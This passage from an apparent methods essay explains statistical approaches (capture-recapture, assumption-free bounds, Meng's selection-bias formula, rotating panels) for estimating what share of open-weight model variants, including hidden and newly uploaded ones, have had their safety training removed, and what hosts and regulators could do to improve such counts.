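| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000, one method only |

The totals are of the same order of magnitude, but this is weak evidence that any of them is complete, because they measure different things. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", and a role-play model may still refuse dangerous requests. Lin and colleagues include base models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had almost 20 million downloads. 10a Labs left out everything before 2024.

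Similar totals could also come from very different lists. Two searches that each find 10,000 models might share all of them or none. The overlap is more informative than the totals, and a tester could calculate it from the repository names. Sokhansanj has published the data, and Lin and colleagues promised to release theirs.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. For example, they mark and release the fish in a first catch, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. The same method works with two lists of models.

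Suppose list A has 1,200 unsafe variants, list B has 900, and 600 are on both. Two-thirds of B is on A. If B is a fair sample of all unsafe variants, then A must contain two-thirds of them, so the total is

1,200 × 900 / 600 = 1,800

The two lists together contain 1,500 different variants out of an estimated total of 1,800, so about 300 are on neither. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 1,740 to 1,860.

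This interval is valid only if being on one list makes a variant no more likely to be on the other. Two keyword searches will rarely meet that condition. Suppose there are 3,000 unsafe variants, and 1,000 of them have obvious names. Search A finds 80% of those and 20% of the other 2,000, while search B finds 70% and 10%. A has 800 + 400 = 1,200 variants, B has 700 + 200 = 900, and the overlap is 560 + 40 = 600. These are the same numbers as above, so the estimate is again 1,800 with the same narrow interval, far below the true 3,000.

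Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If renamed repositories hide 60 of the 600 matches, the estimate rises to 2,000. Making the lists at different times also inflates it, because a variant uploaded after the first search can't be on the first list.

A third list helps correct for variants that are easy to find. Suppose search C finds 60% of the variants with obvious names and 10% of the others. The expected counts are then as follows.

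| Lists | Variants |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 340 |
| A and B only | 260 |
| A and C only | 180 |
| B and C only | 100 |
| A only | 420 |
| B only | 200 |
| C only | 180 |

Taken in pairs, the lists give totals of 1,800, 1,846 and 1,636. They roughly agree, and all are much too low. But a formula that uses all seven counts does better:

missed variants = (on all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

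This gives about 1,100 missed variants. With the 1,680 on at least one list, the total is about 2,780, much closer to the true 3,000. The formula allows any two lists to overlap more than they would by chance. It assumes only that this tendency is equally strong among variants on the third list and those off it, which is not quite true here. The result is also less precise, with a margin of about 410.

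A third list that doesn't depend on names would be even better. If C were a random 30% of all 3,000 variants, it would contain 900 variants, including 360 of the 1,200 on A, and those two lists alone would give the correct estimate of 1,200 × 900 / 360 = 3,000. Records of what people run, like those in *Ollama in the Wild*, are closer to a random sample than another keyword search would be, but they over-represent popular models, and a user can give a modified model any name.

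However many lists there are, the method counts only variants that had some chance of appearing on them. It therefore misses a fine-tune on a hospital's own server, which had no chance of being listed.

### Limits that need no assumption

Even if a tester knows how many variants are hidden, the share of them that are unsafe could be anything from 0 to 100%. If a fraction v of the family is visible and a fraction u of those variants is unsafe, the true share lies between

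v × u and v × u + (1 − v)

Suppose half of all variants are visible and 10% of those are unsafe. The unsafe share of all variants is then between 5%, if every hidden variant is safe, and 55%, if every hidden variant is unsafe.

The gap between the limits always equals the hidden share, so more tests of visible variants can't narrow it. They only reduce the sampling error, which is small by comparison. With 1,000 tests, the range is about 4% to 56%. The limits are nearly useless for rare dangers. If a sample of 1,000 visible variants contains no dangerous ones, the upper limit on the dangerous share is 0.3% for visible variants but about 50% for the whole family.

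A tester can narrow the range by adding an explicit assumption. If hidden variants are at most twice as likely to be unsafe as visible ones, the range is 5% to 15%. If they are also at least half as likely, it is 7.5% to 15%. Readers who reject the assumption can use the wider range.

The hidden share is uncertain. Delangue's 50% figure combines models with data sets, covers only one site and is not broken down by model family. If only a quarter of a family were visible, the range would be 2.5% to 77.5%.

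### How a huge list can be worth little

In practice, many analysts treat a large list as if it were the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how badly this can go wrong. For any list, however it came about, the error of its average is exactly

correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

Here f is the share of the population on the list, and the correlation is between being on the list and having the trait. In a random sample, this correlation is close to zero because chance decides which variants are included.

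Meng applied this to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between taking part in a survey and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

Suppose a family has 200,000 variants, half of them listed, and 10.6% of the whole family is unsafe, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. If the correlation between being listed and being unsafe is −0.05, the unsafe rate among listed variants is lower than the family's rate by 0.05 × 1 × 0.31, or 1.5 percentage points. A small difference between the two groups is enough to produce this error, with 9.1% of listed variants unsafe and 12.1% of hidden ones.

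Running the full test on all 100,000 listed variants would cost about $200 million and, using the ordinary formula, give an estimate of 9.1% plus or minus 0.2 points. That margin would be too narrow, a problem Meng describes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A random sample of 400 from the whole family would cost about $800,000 and typically be about as far from the truth, but its margin of 3 points would accurately reflect the likely error.

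A list has to cover nearly the whole family before its size makes up for selection bias. With the same correlation, a list of 90% of the family is about as informative as a random sample of 3,600 variants, and a list of 99% is about as informative as a random sample of 39,600.

Meng could calculate the correlation because the election showed how everyone had voted. Nobody has comparable data for hidden variants, and even the sign of the correlation is uncertain. Makers of dangerous variants have reasons to hide them, but many private fine-tunes may be ordinary business tools that are safer than the average public upload.

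### A family that keeps growing

Even a list that was complete on the day of the sample soon has gaps. At about 200 new variants a day, a family of 100,000 gains 73,000 in a year, and 42% of the family is then missing from the list. If 10.6% of the old variants and 20% of the new ones are unsafe, the true unsafe share at the end of the year is 14.6%, not the 10.6% estimated from the sample.

New variants can easily differ from old ones. 10a Labs found that makers published about 89 original models with their safety removed each month until October 2025, and about 338 a month after that. The share of new repositories that used Chinese base models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Estimates weighted by use may go out of date even faster, since interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to a study cited in Hugging Face's spring report.

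The simplest remedy is to sample new variants as they appear. The original sample of 1,000 gave each variant a 1% chance of selection, so a tester who randomly draws two of each day's 200 uploads gives every new variant the same chance. After a year, the combined sample has 1,730 of 173,000 variants and needs no weights. The extra 730 tests cost about $1.5 million at the middle price. The tester should download each chosen variant at once, because some will be gone within weeks. When estimating the share among variants still online, the tester leaves out those that have since disappeared.

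Labour statisticians often use a rotating panel, in which they interview each household several times and replace part of the sample every round. This measures change more precisely than drawing a new sample each time. Suppose a tester has a panel of 600 variants and replaces 100 a month. If each variant's results have a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive months, the margin of error for the monthly change is 1.7 points, compared with 3.5 for two separate samples.

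A panel is less useful for models than for households, because households change, but published weights stay the same unless the maker overwrites them. If an unchanged variant gets a different score, the cause is usually chance or a change in the test, such as an update to the AI judge. A small panel of perhaps 50 variants is enough to watch for large changes in the test, and the rest of the budget can go to new variants.

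### What would widen the list?

Hosts could do the most, and some of the steps they could take would reveal little about anyone. They could keep a public record of deletions and renamings, publish digital fingerprints that let testers recognise exact copies of files, and report how many private variants each base model has. Fingerprints would not link an original to its compressed copies, because compression changes the file. To record that link, a host could suggest a parent model from the configuration file at upload, much as Ajibode and colleagues propose for other missing fields, and ask the uploader to confirm it.

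To learn how private variants behave, a host would have to test some of them, and even a small random sample would greatly narrow the estimate. Suppose the visible half of a family is 10% unsafe, and the host tests 400 random variants from the private half and finds 12% unsafe. The estimate for the whole family is then 11%, with a margin of about 1.6 points. Without the test, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

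But private models can contain patients' records or trade secrets, which their answers might reveal. The host could run the tests on its own machines and publish only the totals. Some customers would still object and move their models where no tester could reach them. Asking for permission would be fairer, but companies that agree may have safer models than those that refuse, which is the same selection problem that Meng warned about.

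Model makers can use the licence to require people to name the parent model, and those that offer fine-tuning as a service already have a complete list of the variants made with that service. They know much less about open models. NPR notes that people run these on their own computers, so the developers can't see what users ask.

Regulators have their own reasons to want better records. In *Open source AI project*, Berkouk and Charles (2025) of France's data protection authority call the traceability of models and data sets on Hugging Face a major issue for personal data. A legal duty to register every variant would go further, but it would burden hobbyists, and people with something to hide would be the least likely to comply.

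Such a register could even make the list more misleading. Suppose a family has 200,000 variants, half visible and half hidden, and 10% of each half is unsafe. If 50,000 hidden variants then register and all of them are safe, the unsafe share on the list falls to 6.7%, although the true share is still 10%. The range of possible true shares, with no assumptions about the hidden variants, still narrows from 5–55% to 5–30%.

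Removing unsafe models from a site has a similar effect on the figures. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had already spread to five other platforms. If a host deleted all 2,000 variants in group C of the running example, the unsafe share on its list would fall from 10.6% to 9.0%, even if people still shared all of them elsewhere.
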